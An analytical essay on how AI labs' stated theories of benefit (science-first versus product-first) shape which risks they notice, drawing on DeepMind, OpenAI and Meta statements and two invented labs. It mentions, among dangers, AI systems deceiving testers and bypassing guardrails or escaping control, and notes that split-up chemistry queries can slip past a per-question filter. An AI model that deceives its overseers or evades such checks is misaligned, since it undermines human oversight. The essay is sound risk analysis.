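# How an AI lab's theory of benefit shapes what it builds and which risks it notices

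## What a theory of benefit is and how it could steer a lab

AI labs, the companies that train the largest AI models, publicly explain why the world should want what they are building. A lab's *theory of benefit* is its account of what good its AI will do, for whom, and how. For example, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that AI would give everyone more freedom to pursue their own goals. People would have personal assistants with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability, and would use them through everyday devices such as glasses.

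Theories of benefit differ most on how AI's benefits will reach people. On the *science-first* view, AI's main good will come through discoveries, such as new medicines, which then reach everyone. For example, a few biologists use a model that predicts the shapes of proteins to find a drug, and after laboratory work and trials, the drug helps patients who have never used the model. On the *product-first* view, the main good will come from many people using general tools directly for their own purposes, as when one person opens an app and asks a chatbot to explain a medical bill, and another uses it to plan a small business. Because the two routes put very different people in contact with the model, a lab's theory of benefit might affect which dangers its staff come across.

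Five labs matter most here. Google DeepMind was formed by merging DeepMind, which started in 2010, with Google Brain. It makes the Gemini models and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as profit. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and wants to give every user of those apps a personal AI agent. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the Grok chatbot. According to Quartz, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the lab is now called SpaceXAI.

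Science-first and product-first are simplified types that help in comparing labs, and every large lab now mixes them. In a staff message that Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis repeated his long-held view that AI's "No.1 application" should be human health. In the same message, he also celebrated the Gemini app's more than 950 million monthly users. At OpenAI, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write in *Built for broad benefit* that they want to give everyone on Earth a personal AI, and they also list faster scientific progress among their goals. SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* describes the company as dedicated to scientific discovery, and a few lines later names a companion chatbot as its flagship. By July 2026, the company was pitching its newest model mainly for coding and office work, according to Axios'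 *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic is harder to place between the two types. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, its leaders take on the task of guiding the world safely through a technological revolution, so their promise already assumes a danger. Labs differ in how much they emphasize each aim, and what a lab gives up when the two compete is better evidence of its emphasis than the goals it lists.

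A *threat model* is a specific account of how harm could happen: who or what causes it, by what steps, and to whom. For example, a malicious person uses a drug-design model to find a poisonous compound, buys the ingredients, makes the compound and releases it in a crowd. Spelling out the steps lets people disagree more usefully than they could about a vague claim like "AI could be dangerous." Zuckerberg discusses roughly this case in a longer essay of August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, and grants that tools for designing drugs could also help in designing harmful compounds. But he argues that people have been able to make such compounds for decades and rarely have, perhaps because there is no money in it, and that governments would do better to control physical materials than knowledge. AI changes little if attacks have been rare because people lack the motive, but it could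 change a great deal if they lack the skill.

In the same essay, Zuckerberg says that, on the question of how humanity keeps control of AI, the "most dangerous scenario" is one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. The Associated Press report on the essay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), repeats that reading in its headline. The danger he ranks highest would block the route by which Meta's promised benefit would arrive. One would expect this ranking if promises steer attention, but also if Meta's business interests had shaped both the promise and the fear. Zuckerberg knows of other dangers, since the essay also covers job losses, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he ranks them lower.

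### The causal chain

The claim that a theory of benefit steers a lab's attention combines five smaller claims: that the promised benefit shapes which capabilities the lab builds, that those capabilities determine which users it reaches, that those users generate the evidence it collects, that this evidence influences which specialists it hires, and that those specialists determine which risks it notices. Each of these could be true or false independently of the others.

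| Link | What it would look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Promised benefit to capabilities built | A lab that promises medicines spends heavily on biology models | Labs with opposite promises spend their people, computing power and money in much the same way |
| Capabilities built to users reached | A biology model draws a few thousand researchers; a chatbot draws the public | One general model serves both groups |
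| Users reached to evidence collected | Conversations contain signs of distress; laboratory tests turn up toxicity | Labs learn mostly from their own tests before release, whoever the users are |
| Evidence collected to specialists hired | Reports of distress lead a lab to hire psychologists | Labs hire specialists before any evidence comes in, or because a law requires it |
| Specialists hired to risks noticed | A psychologist recognises dependence; a virologist recognises a dangerous protocol | Labs with very different staff name the same risks |

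Every row is plausible, but a chain of plausible steps can still produce a weak effect. If each of the five links held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in about one case in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). These numbers are invented, and the real links are surely not independent, but the arithmetic is a reason to test each link separately.

A lab can also bypass the chain, as when founders who fear a pandemic hire a virologist before the company has any users. Influence can also run in the other direction, as when many complaints lead executives to rewrite the lab's promise. A match between a lab's promise and its worries would not show that one caused the other, because money, law or the beliefs of the staff could have produced both.

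### How a firm's structure rations attention

The later links in the chain depend on whether information that one employee has reaches the people in the company who decide. The standard account of this in organisation theory is the attention-based view of the firm, which Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, developed from the work of the economist Herbert Simon. It assumes that people can attend to only a few things at a time. "Attention" here means noticing, interpreting, and spending time and effort on both *issues* (problems, opportunities and threats) and *answers* (the responses a firm has available). A firm can therefore fail to attend to a danger because nobody has a category for it or because nobody can think of a response.

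The argument then has three steps. First, what decision-makers do depends on what they focus on, and focusing on one matter makes them quicker to see and act on it and slower with everything else. Second, their focus depends more on their situation than on their character. Ocasio's evidence for this step is a set of field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People in a clean place littered less after they saw somebody else drop litter there. Seeing the offence probably reminded them of the rule against littering, since imitation would have made them litter more. Third, a firm creates its managers' situations through *channels*, such as meetings, reports and approval procedures, each with its own agenda, deadline and list of participants. For example, Ocasio says a committee will think more about production problems if it meets in the factory than if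 it meets at headquarters.

Ocasio argues that the channels are shaped by the firm's resources, the positions in its division of labour, its influential people (above all the chief executive, but also outsiders such as investors and the business press) and its "rules of the game", the mostly unwritten understanding of what the organisation is for and what earns rewards. A theory of benefit belongs among those rules only if staff believe it or their promotions depend on it, so a promise that appears only on a website would not steer the lab.

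The labs have channels of this kind. In the August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg says that Meta's board approves the safety criteria for releasing models and reviews each release against them. On Ocasio's account, the wording of those criteria matters a great deal, because a danger they don't cover has no automatic place on the board's agenda.

Joseph et al. (2024) observe in *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* that the attention-based view has become influential in strategy research. Its obvious weakness as a predictive tool is that it is hard to refute. Ocasio presents it as explaining both the firms that adapt to change and the firms that fail to, and concedes that its mechanisms are very general. Findings about littering in a car park also may not apply to a decision to release an AI model. The theory is most useful for directing an investigator's attention to who attends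 the release meeting, what the agenda includes and whose report arrives in time.

### What people assume a technology is for

The right people can also receive information and misinterpret it. Orlikowski and Gash (1993) studied how this happens in *Technological Frames*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1994. A *technological frame* is the set of assumptions, expectations and knowledge that members of a group use to understand a technology, including what they think it is for and what they expect from using it. Frames save people from having to rethink a tool each time they use it, but they can also keep people from seeing what doesn't fit them. Orlikowski and Gash cite the calculator maker Facit, whose executives were so sure of their mechanical machines that they could not take electronic ones seriously until the company was close to failure.

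Their own case was a consulting firm of more than 10,000 employees, which they call Alpha. It had bought Lotus Notes, a program for sharing messages and documents, for all its consultants. One of the two researchers spent five months in 1991 studying its introduction in one office and conducted over ninety interviews across the firm. The technologists who installed Notes thought it would transform the business, and they measured success by the number of users and servers. The consultants thought it was "big email" or guessed it was a new version of their spreadsheet, and they wanted to know whether it brought in fees.

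The groups also disagreed about risk. The technologists thought Notes raised no new issues of confidentiality, security or data quality, because the firm's existing norms would carry over from paper. Consultants worried that managers might take clients' financial information to a competitor, that a stranger in another city might rely on a half-finished opinion, and that a court might demand the databases in a malpractice suit. In the early months most consultants used Notes for little besides email, so the firm got little of the expertise sharing it had bought Notes for.

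Alpha's chief information officer had already thought about confidentiality and had an answer ready, so the frame influenced the later judgment of whether the old rules were good enough. Alpha also assessed its technologists on whether the system ran, as Orlikowski and Gash point out, so incentives may explain part of what looks like a difference in outlook. The case covers one office in its first months with the software and doesn't establish whether the consultants' fears were justified.

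### Two invented labs

A hypothetical lab named Alder builds a model that proposes drug molecules for 300 chemists at partner companies. Every week the head of research, several chemists and a toxicologist review laboratory tests of the model's suggestions. One week the toxicologist points out that a model that has learned to avoid poisons must have learned what makes a molecule poisonous, and that reversing one setting would make it search for them. This is a *dual-use* problem, meaning that the same knowledge serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The toxicologist understands the risk and raises it at a meeting where toxicity is already on the agenda and the head of research can restrict access to the model.

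That same month, a chemist at a partner company writes to Alder's support desk that a colleague has stopped running confirmatory tests because the model's answers always sound so confident. The support desk files the message under requests for training. Alder employs nobody who studies how people come to over-trust software, and the head of research never hears about the message.

A second lab, Birch, runs a chatbot with 40 million users. One of them talks to it for six hours a day and has stopped seeing friends. The growth team assumes that people use the product when it helps them, so its dashboard ranks this person among Birch's best customers. A moderator with a background in counselling, who views the user through a different frame, reads a complaint from the user's sister and sees someone in trouble. The moderator's view will reach the head of product only if it has a channel, which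 at Birch would be a slot for the moderators' report in the release meeting.

Meanwhile, someone using another account asks Birch's chatbot forty chemistry questions over two weeks. An automatic filter checks each one separately and passes them all. A moderator glances at the account and assumes the questions are homework. Birch has no toxicologist like Alder's, who might have recognised the sequence.

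The two theories agree so far, but they differ on whether Alder would catch its poison problem. Ocasio's channels suggest that Alder is well placed to do so. Technological frames give a reason for doubt, because people who think of their model as a way to cure disease may hear the toxicologist out and conclude, like Alpha's technologists, that the existing rules of pharmaceutical research already cover the matter. Science-first work could make a lab more or less alert to dual use, and theory alone does not settle which.

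The stories fit the causal chain because their details were chosen to fit it. They would no longer fit if Birch hired a toxicologist. A regulator or a newspaper could also bring chemical weapons to its attention, even if its users never mentioned them. Ocasio also allows for preparation, in which people who already consider an issue important watch for it before it appears. This suggests a narrower and more defensible claim, that a theory of benefit should matter least for famous dangers, which every lab hears about from outside, and most for dangers that nobody has told the lab to look for.

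A single company may also mix the types, with Alder and Birch as two of its departments. Under the arrangement that Pichai and Hassabis announced in August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind, including the Gemini models and app. Hassabis becomes chair of Google DeepMind and continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, its sister company for drug discovery. Ocasio expects how much people value an issue to vary with their position in the division of labour. In a company like Google, then, much depends on whether a warning that one team understands reaches the team that needs it.

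### Noticing, publishing and acting

Outsiders rarely see a lab notice a risk directly, so they infer it from the lab's papers, policies and product changes. In practice, these signs of concern don't always occur together, so they aren't interchangeable.

A lab *notices* a risk when somebody inside it recognises a way that harm could happen. Strictly, as Ocasio says, it is individuals who pay attention. Recognising a possible harm is different from thinking it deserves a response. *Is that an opportunity?* (2017) describes two stages for top managers, who first identify a change in the environment as a potential opportunity and then form a belief about whether it is worth pursuing. The same division suits risks equally well. Alpha's chief information officer, for example, had considered confidentiality and decided that it needed nothing new.

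*Acting* means changing something, such as how a model is trained, who may use it, or whether it is released. Ocasio notes that when an executive committee adopts a plan, the firm has already made a decision, but carrying out the plan takes many more decisions, which may never be made. A written safety policy is therefore weak evidence of what a lab will do when a model is due for release.

Publishing about a risk is separate from noticing it or acting on it. Alder might lock the setting that turns its model towards poisons and tell no one. Birch might publish a careful paper on emotional dependence and leave its chatbot unchanged. It might also buy a filter for questions about weapons because a competitor has one, even though no employee has thought through how an attack would work. Ranking the two labs by their papers would put Birch far ahead, though only Alder dealt with a danger its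 own staff had found.

The error would also be systematic, because a count of publications will tend to understate how much science-first teams know about the danger closest to their own work. A researcher who finds that a drug model can design poisons has a good reason to keep the details private, since they could help someone make the poisons. A finding that lonely people lean on chatbots may embarrass a company or expose it to lawsuits, but publishing it wouldn't help an attacker.

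## The case for science first

Demis Hassabis and two co-founders started DeepMind in 2010 with a two-step business plan: "solve intelligence", then "use it to solve everything else". The plan confused the few British venture capitalists they approached, Hassabis recalled at Stanford (McDowell, 2026). He had meant it literally. DeepMind would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and use it to answer the big open questions in science and medicine. Hassabis now includes productivity and much else in "everything else". The mission had hardly changed by DeepMind's tenth year, when he wrote in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019) that the company existed to answer the world's biggest questions by understanding and recreating intelligence.

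As a child, Hassabis wanted to know what time is and how gravity fits with quantum physics. He decided there were too many such questions for one lifetime, so he would build a tool to speed up the experts in every field. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google colleague, he expects human experts to keep supplying the hypotheses for the next decade or so, while AI makes them perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. He looks for what he calls "root node" problems in the tree of knowledge, each of which opens a new branch of research once solved. Solving them is how a tool that only scientists use could end up helping billions of people.

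### Leaving AI in the lab for longer

In 2025 Hassabis told the Guardian that he would have kept AI in the lab longer if the choice had been his, and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". The video journalist Cleo Abram read the remark back to him in April 2026, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, and he stood by it. Ideally, he said, the best scientists would have built AGI together, as in CERN, Europe's jointly run particle physics laboratory, and would have understood each step before taking the next. This might have taken a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, researchers would have used ideas from the general work to build specialised systems, and the public would have had the resulting cures, energy sources and materials.

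Hassabis doesn't set this out as a formal argument, but it amounts to something like the following:

1. Scientific discoveries are public goods, and they reach people who never use AI.
2. Narrow tools can deliver many of these discoveries, with less general danger than a system that can do almost anything.
3. Since narrow tools bring benefits in the meantime, the world can afford to build general AI slowly.
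4. Slow, cooperative work gives scientists time to understand each system before they build a stronger one.
5. So labs should put scientific tools first and keep general systems in the laboratory for longer.

The argument is mainly about the order in which things should arrive, and it doesn't depend on chatbots being useless or AGI being a mistake.

### AlphaFold as the proof of concept

Proteins carry out most functions in living cells. Each is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding a single shape by experiment could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A computer can't try every possible shape, because an average protein could in principle fold in about 10^300 ways.

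AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades. Because chains of amino acids don't fold at random, these examples contain patterns, which the model uses to search only a tiny fraction of the possible shapes. Within seconds, it produces a prediction and estimates how reliable each part is. The prediction shows a single fixed shape, although proteins move. AlphaFold 3, the next version, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs.

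Groups that made such programs had usually set up a server where scientists submitted a sequence and waited for the result. Hassabis told Abram that he began doing sums on his phone during a 2021 meeting where DeepMind was discussing such a server. Science knew of about 200 million proteins. At ten seconds per protein, one machine would take about 63 years, so 64 machines could finish in a year. DeepMind predicted the structures of them all and published the results in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute.

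At Stanford, Hassabis gave two reasons for giving the protein structures away. A single organisation could have explored only a small part of their uses, and DeepMind had trained AlphaFold on data that biologists had made public. He also said that the structures would have been hugely valuable as private property, and that not every company would have released them. This complicates the claim that discoveries are public goods. Economists use the term for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. Using knowledge of a protein's shape never leaves less for others, but its owner can prevent them from using it by not publishing it. Hassabis has a different plan for Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold. He hopes that it will earn money from diseases of richer countries, make drug discovery much cheaper,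 and then find cures for neglected diseases without needing a financial return.

Scientists use AlphaFold widely. FEBS Network's *AlphaFold five years on*, which summarises Google's own account, reports more than 3 million users in over 190 countries. Hassabis's favourite result is the structure of the nuclear pore complex, the huge ring that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. Several teams worked it out by combining AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data. He also points to non-profit groups working on malaria and Chagas disease. These groups have little money for laboratory work on protein structures, but with the structures already available, they can go straight to looking for drugs.

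It is harder to establish how much all this has sped up science. Google DeepMind (2025) cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which had Google DeepMind's support but kept control of the method and the report. In that analysis, researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and work linked to AlphaFold was twice as likely as typical structural biology to be cited in clinical articles. But the economists Hill and Stein (2026) find in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that the rate at which biologists determine structures by experiment has stayed almost the same since the release.

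These findings can both be true, since one is about AlphaFold's users and the other is about the whole field. The users may have been a minority, or may already have been outpacing their colleagues. A flat rate of experiments doesn't show that AlphaFold failed, because its main promise was to help biologists who need a structure as a starting point for other work. But the flat rate is a reason not to treat 3 million users as a measure of discoveries.

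### How long patients wait

Abram told Hassabis that she had struggled to find an available drug whose development AlphaFold had sped up. He didn't name one, and said that most of the work is still basic biology, though some drugs have reached clinical trials and he hopes to see dozens within a few years. Developing a drug takes about ten years on average, and only about 10% of candidates get through clinical trials.

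Hassabis responds to the objection about slowness by saying that AI will shorten the search. In Isomorphic's approach, a model designs a compound, predicts how strongly it will bind to the target protein, and then checks whether it would also bind to any of the other 20,000 or so proteins in the human body, which could cause side effects. The model changes the compound and repeats the process many times, and chemists make only the most promising candidates. In Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025), Hassabis said that within the next couple of years he would like drug discovery to take months instead of years.

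But this mostly speeds up the work before human trials. Drug development as a whole will become much faster or more reliable only if compounds designed this way also fail less often. Isomorphic expects this, but only trials can establish it. Hassabis said in the spring of 2026 that the company had 18 or 19 drug programmes. If all of them reached trials and succeeded at the average rate, they would produce about two medicines.

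A slow benefit can still be a large one, since a good drug helps patients for decades. The slowness matters more for the claim that the world can wait for general AI. If narrow tools take 15 years to produce cures, people living through a 10- or 20-year delay in AGI might spend most of it without the cures or AGI. Hassabis conceded part of this when he told the Stanford audience that there ought to be 20 AlphaFolds by now, and that the industry has to stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and do it.

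### Whether narrow tools are enough

A narrow tool like AlphaFold carries less general danger because it can't write a phishing email or carry out a week-long task on its own. In the same interview with Abram, Hassabis said he worries mainly that bad actors will use AI for harm and that AI systems themselves will go off the rails as they become more capable and autonomous. A protein model gives little cause for the second worry. Its narrowness does much less to reduce the first, because knowledge of biology is dual-use and a specialised tool could be exactly what a specialised attacker wants.

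A more serious problem is that the best discoveries may need general systems. Hassabis looks for three features when judging whether today's techniques suit a scientific problem: an enormous space of possible answers, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective. Protein folding had all three. The question of what time is, which helped draw him into AI, has no clear objective. He thinks that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and someone has to do that before a tool like AlphaFold can be used. No collection of systems like AlphaFold would pass one of his proposed tests for AGI, which is to train a system on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

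General research also helped produce AlphaFold. DeepMind began the project after its AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and reused AlphaGo's idea of learning which possibilities are worth searching. More recently, a version of Gemini, a general model, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Hassabis can reply that his plan included general AI. He wanted to develop it carefully and, as he put it at Stanford, "break off bits" for specialised uses along the way. The narrow tools would be by-products of the general research, and a lab could have them without releasing the general system to the public. This seems to answer the objection for problems like protein folding. For the deepest questions, however, people would have to wait for AGI, so the argument that narrow tools let them wait without losing much doesn't apply.

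A science-first lab also has its own reasons to worry about losing control of AI. DeepMind's founders planned to build AGI first and then use it to develop medicines, and AGI was the most dangerous system they could imagine building. They therefore had more to worry about than the toxic compounds and dangerous viruses one might expect to be the main concerns of a lab devoted to medicines.

### What a lab can learn without users

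The case for care rests on Hassabis's contrast between the scientific method and a "hacker mentality" of building first and asking questions later. A few weeks before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he was already warning against "moving fast and breaking things", and he compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*).

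Hassabis now accepts the obvious objection, that a system's makers may understand it badly until other people use it. He told Abram that however good a company's own tests are, its staff can't fully know a system until the public has tried it on a huge scale, and he counts that feedback among the benefits of the way things turned out. He also thinks it is probably better for society to encounter AI in stages than to have AGI arrive suddenly.

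For example, he said his own lab, DeepMind, had language systems roughly equivalent to ChatGPT before OpenAI released it, but nobody there foresaw how popular such a system would be. The researchers were so close to the technology that they mainly saw its flaws, such as its tendency to make things up, and didn't realise that people would find it useful anyway. Experts who missed the ordinary uses of a chatbot could presumably also miss the harms that come with those uses.

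The defender of science first has a decent answer for a tool like AlphaFold. Its millions of users are trained to doubt predictions, and its database marks which parts of each prediction are less reliable. The answer is weaker for a general system that stays in the laboratory. Scientists at an AI version of CERN would criticise one another's methods and might well catch a model that deceived its testers, but they wouldn't find out what happens when someone talks to the model every night for a year.

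It is also unclear whether any lab could have taken the slow path alone. Hassabis describes the current competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab gains by hurrying whatever the others do, though all would be safer if everyone slowed down. Language turned out to be easier for AI than he had expected, ChatGPT showed that language models would sell, and a commercial race followed. His case for care therefore depends on coordination, and in 2026 he proposed a way to bring some about.

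### The risks in Hassabis's July 2026 essay

Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, a few weeks before he handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind. He proposes an American standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the government, to test the most capable models. At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before a lab could deploy it in the United States, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough. Thirty days is far shorter than the extra decade or two he would ideally want, but the purpose is similar.

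The essay covers these dangers:

| Danger | What Hassabis writes about it |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Frontier models already pose challenges for cybersecurity |
| Biological and nuclear threats | They may emerge soon as capabilities advance |
| Loss of control | Increasingly agentic systems that improve themselves will need robust safeguards |
| Deception and evasion | Tests could look for signs of deception and attempts to bypass guardrails |
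| Unknown problems | Some issues will become clear only over time |
| A commercial and geopolitical race | Progress at the frontier is outpacing understanding |
| Flaws found after release | Labs should work with the standards body to fix critical vulnerabilities |
| Economic upheaval | A world without scarcity may need new economic models if everyone is to thrive |
| Loss of meaning | People will have to ask what purpose is and how the human condition might change |

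He also recommends strong cybersecurity inside labs and vetting of key staff, which implies that he worries about theft or insiders. He recommends keeping test questions secret so that labs can't tune their models to them. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, an interview about the essay, he called today's cyber risks "warning shots". He said that within 18 months, these cyber capabilities and more dangerous biological and nuclear ones could be in open-source models that no government controls.

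In the essay, Hassabis doesn't discuss any harm to users, such as emotional dependence, bad medical advice or reinforced delusions, and he doesn't mention children. The closest he comes is recommending that labs put digital watermarks on AI-generated images, which protects people from being fooled by someone else's picture more than it protects the person using the model.

The essay may focus on weapons and loss of control because it proposes a body to test models for national security. But Hassabis ranked the risks in much the same order when he was speaking freely. He told Abram that deepfakes and misinformation are minor compared with the dangers of highly capable AI, and he mentioned chatbots making things up only as a flaw that engineers are still fixing. At Stanford, when the university's president asked him about the public's worries over AI, including privacy and jobs, Hassabis agreed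 that people are right to be concerned, then talked about vast economic and philosophical change. He came closest to discussing individual users in the same conversation, when he suggested that labs should build tools first and let society decide later whether it wants AI that at least seems conscious.

A lack of users can't explain the omission, because Hassabis was running the lab behind the Gemini app when he wrote the essay, and he and Pichai celebrated the app's huge audience a few weeks later. If the causal chain described earlier holds, contact with that many people should have made him aware of their troubles. Perhaps it did, and he judged them small next to a pandemic or an AI that escapes control, as someone with a quite different theory of benefit might also do. The threats from cyberattacks and biological weapons are so well known that any lab leader would probably list them.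 His emphasis on the race is more distinctive. He gives a central place to the race, which spoiled his plan for a patient scientific project, much as Zuckerberg ranked highest the danger that would keep AI out of ordinary people's hands.

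## The case for putting products in people's hands

Hassabis would have kept general AI in the laboratory for another decade or two. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants people to have it early and use it as they like. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says the company aims to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible".

He argues that people have different needs and should have wide latitude in how they use AI. Altman and Pachocki mention caring for an ageing parent and understanding a legal decision. No committee of scientists could list all such problems, because each depends on details only the person involved knows. A general tool can help a tenant answer an eviction notice in time for a Friday deadline. The benefit is much smaller than that of a new medicine, but it doesn't have to wait for a clinical trial, and hundreds of millions of people could each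 have something like it.

Altman also expects wide access to spread power. He sees two possible futures, one in which a few companies control superintelligence and another in which power is decentralised among people. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that nobody should have the ring. This is a serious objection to Hassabis's slow plan. If the best scientists kept AGI in a shared laboratory for 20 years, a small group would have abilities nobody else had, and everyone else would have to trust them.

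But people can use a technology without controlling it. ChatGPT's users depend on a model that OpenAI can change, reprice or withdraw. Altman partly accepts this, since he wants democratic processes, and not only labs, to settle the key decisions about AI. But in October 2022, he emailed OpenAI's board to say he wanted to release a model that people could run on their own computers, partly because this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Such a release would have given users more freedom but left them with fewer suppliers.

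Altman's argument about adaptation also gives a safety reason for wide access. He writes that society needs time to contend with each level of AI capability, understand it and find a way forward. A school, for example, can't work out how to set homework around a chatbot that nobody outside a lab has tried.

### Electricity and the three phases

Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. At first, electricity gave people light in the evening and spared them some of the hardest housework. The larger effects came as more people had it and found new uses for it, and as machines and computers sped up medicine and engineering. By the end of the century, average lifespan had risen about 23 years. They credit much of this to better healthcare, sanitation and living standards, which electrification often supported.

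The comparison supports the product-first view less clearly than it seems to. A family with electric light decides for itself how to spend the evening, which is the kind of choice Altman and Pachocki want AI to give people. But many of the extra years came from medicine and sanitation, which help people whatever they do with electricity at home. That is much closer to how Hassabis expects AI to help people.

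Altman and Pachocki discuss AI's dangers by comparing it to cars, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. They call this kind of protection *resilience*, meaning whatever helps society withstand and recover from disruptions that AI causes. Societies added most of these protections after cars were already on the road, which fits the argument for learning through use, but many people died in the meantime.

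They divide OpenAI's history into three phases. It began with research toward AGI and became a product company once the research was useful. It is now entering a phase in which AI reshapes the economy and the main task is to make advanced AI cheap, safe and easy enough for everybody to use. OpenAI (2024) gives a plainer reason for the move into products. In 2019 the company had estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion, and by 2020 it needed to show that its technology could earn money, so it built its first product. This effort to raise money also taught OpenAI a real lesson about safety. By its own account, it learned how much safety in the real world differed from what it had expected in the lab.

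### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

*Iterative deployment* means releasing successive models to the public so that the lab and society learn from each before the next. Altman traces the idea to GPT-2, a language model that predicted the next word and could continue a passage for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead. In May 2019 it adopted *staged release*, in which a lab releases larger and larger versions of a model, with time between them to study the effects.

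The first version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. That was about 8% of the full model's size, as MIT Technology Review noted. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November.

OpenAI gave outside researchers early access to the larger GPT-2 models. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text on a ten-point scale. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more inclined to release it. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist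 ideologies. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse in practice, and it released the full model.

The most informative of these results came from experiments by invited researchers. Public use of GPT-2 added little beyond a lack of reported problems. The episode is therefore better evidence for releasing a model slowly and letting outsiders test it than for learning from millions of users.

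OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out the reasoning most fully. The company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. A lab that expects a jump can only practise for it, by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need, which is how OpenAI now describes its handling of GPT-2. If progress is continuous, however, a lab can make the next system safer by learning from the current one. Each release shows how people misuse a model in practice, gives society time to adjust and delivers some of the benefit early. OpenAI concludes that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

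Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, helped announce GPT-2. He praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting GPT-2's history, Fortune (2025) reported. According to The Decoder, he believes GPT-2's gradual release already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment.

Altman's 2026 version is closer to Brundage's, since he says the worry about GPT-2 led OpenAI to discover the strategy. He also calls the worry obviously misplaced in retrospect, but nobody could have known in February 2019 how little misuse would turn up. OpenAI found out by releasing the model in stages. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman says iterative deployment was controversial at first and ranks it among the company's best decisions. *Our principles* expands it into a programme of resilience, in which OpenAI would work with governments and other companies on society's defences.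 Altman adds that it isn't the only safety strategy, because OpenAI must also make the systems themselves safe.

### When learning from release works

Learning from releases protects people only if early harms are small, visible and reversible, and resemble the later ones.

In its 2023 strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wanted people to work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". It hoped to avoid situations in which the world has only one chance to get something right. Society can learn from a first failure when the harm is spam, but not when it is a pandemic, because the first failure could be the catastrophe if a model supplies the step an attacker was missing.

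Misuse was already hard to detect with GPT-2. OpenAI built a program that caught about 95% of the full model's writing. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in a hundred came from a machine. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 correctly and 495 wrongly, so about five flags in six would be mistakes. In its August 2019 update, OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The company also admitted that it couldn't be aware of all threats, so its report of "no strong evidence of misuse" partly reflected its limited ability to detect misuse.

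Whether a lab can reverse a release depends on how it releases the model. OpenAI couldn't take back GPT-2's parameters once people had downloaded them. It can retrain or withdraw the models behind ChatGPT, because they run on its own servers, although this doesn't undo what has already happened to a user.

Resemblance between earlier and later models is the hardest condition to check. OpenAI itself warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. The company's 2019 research on convincing text did little to prepare it for such a model.

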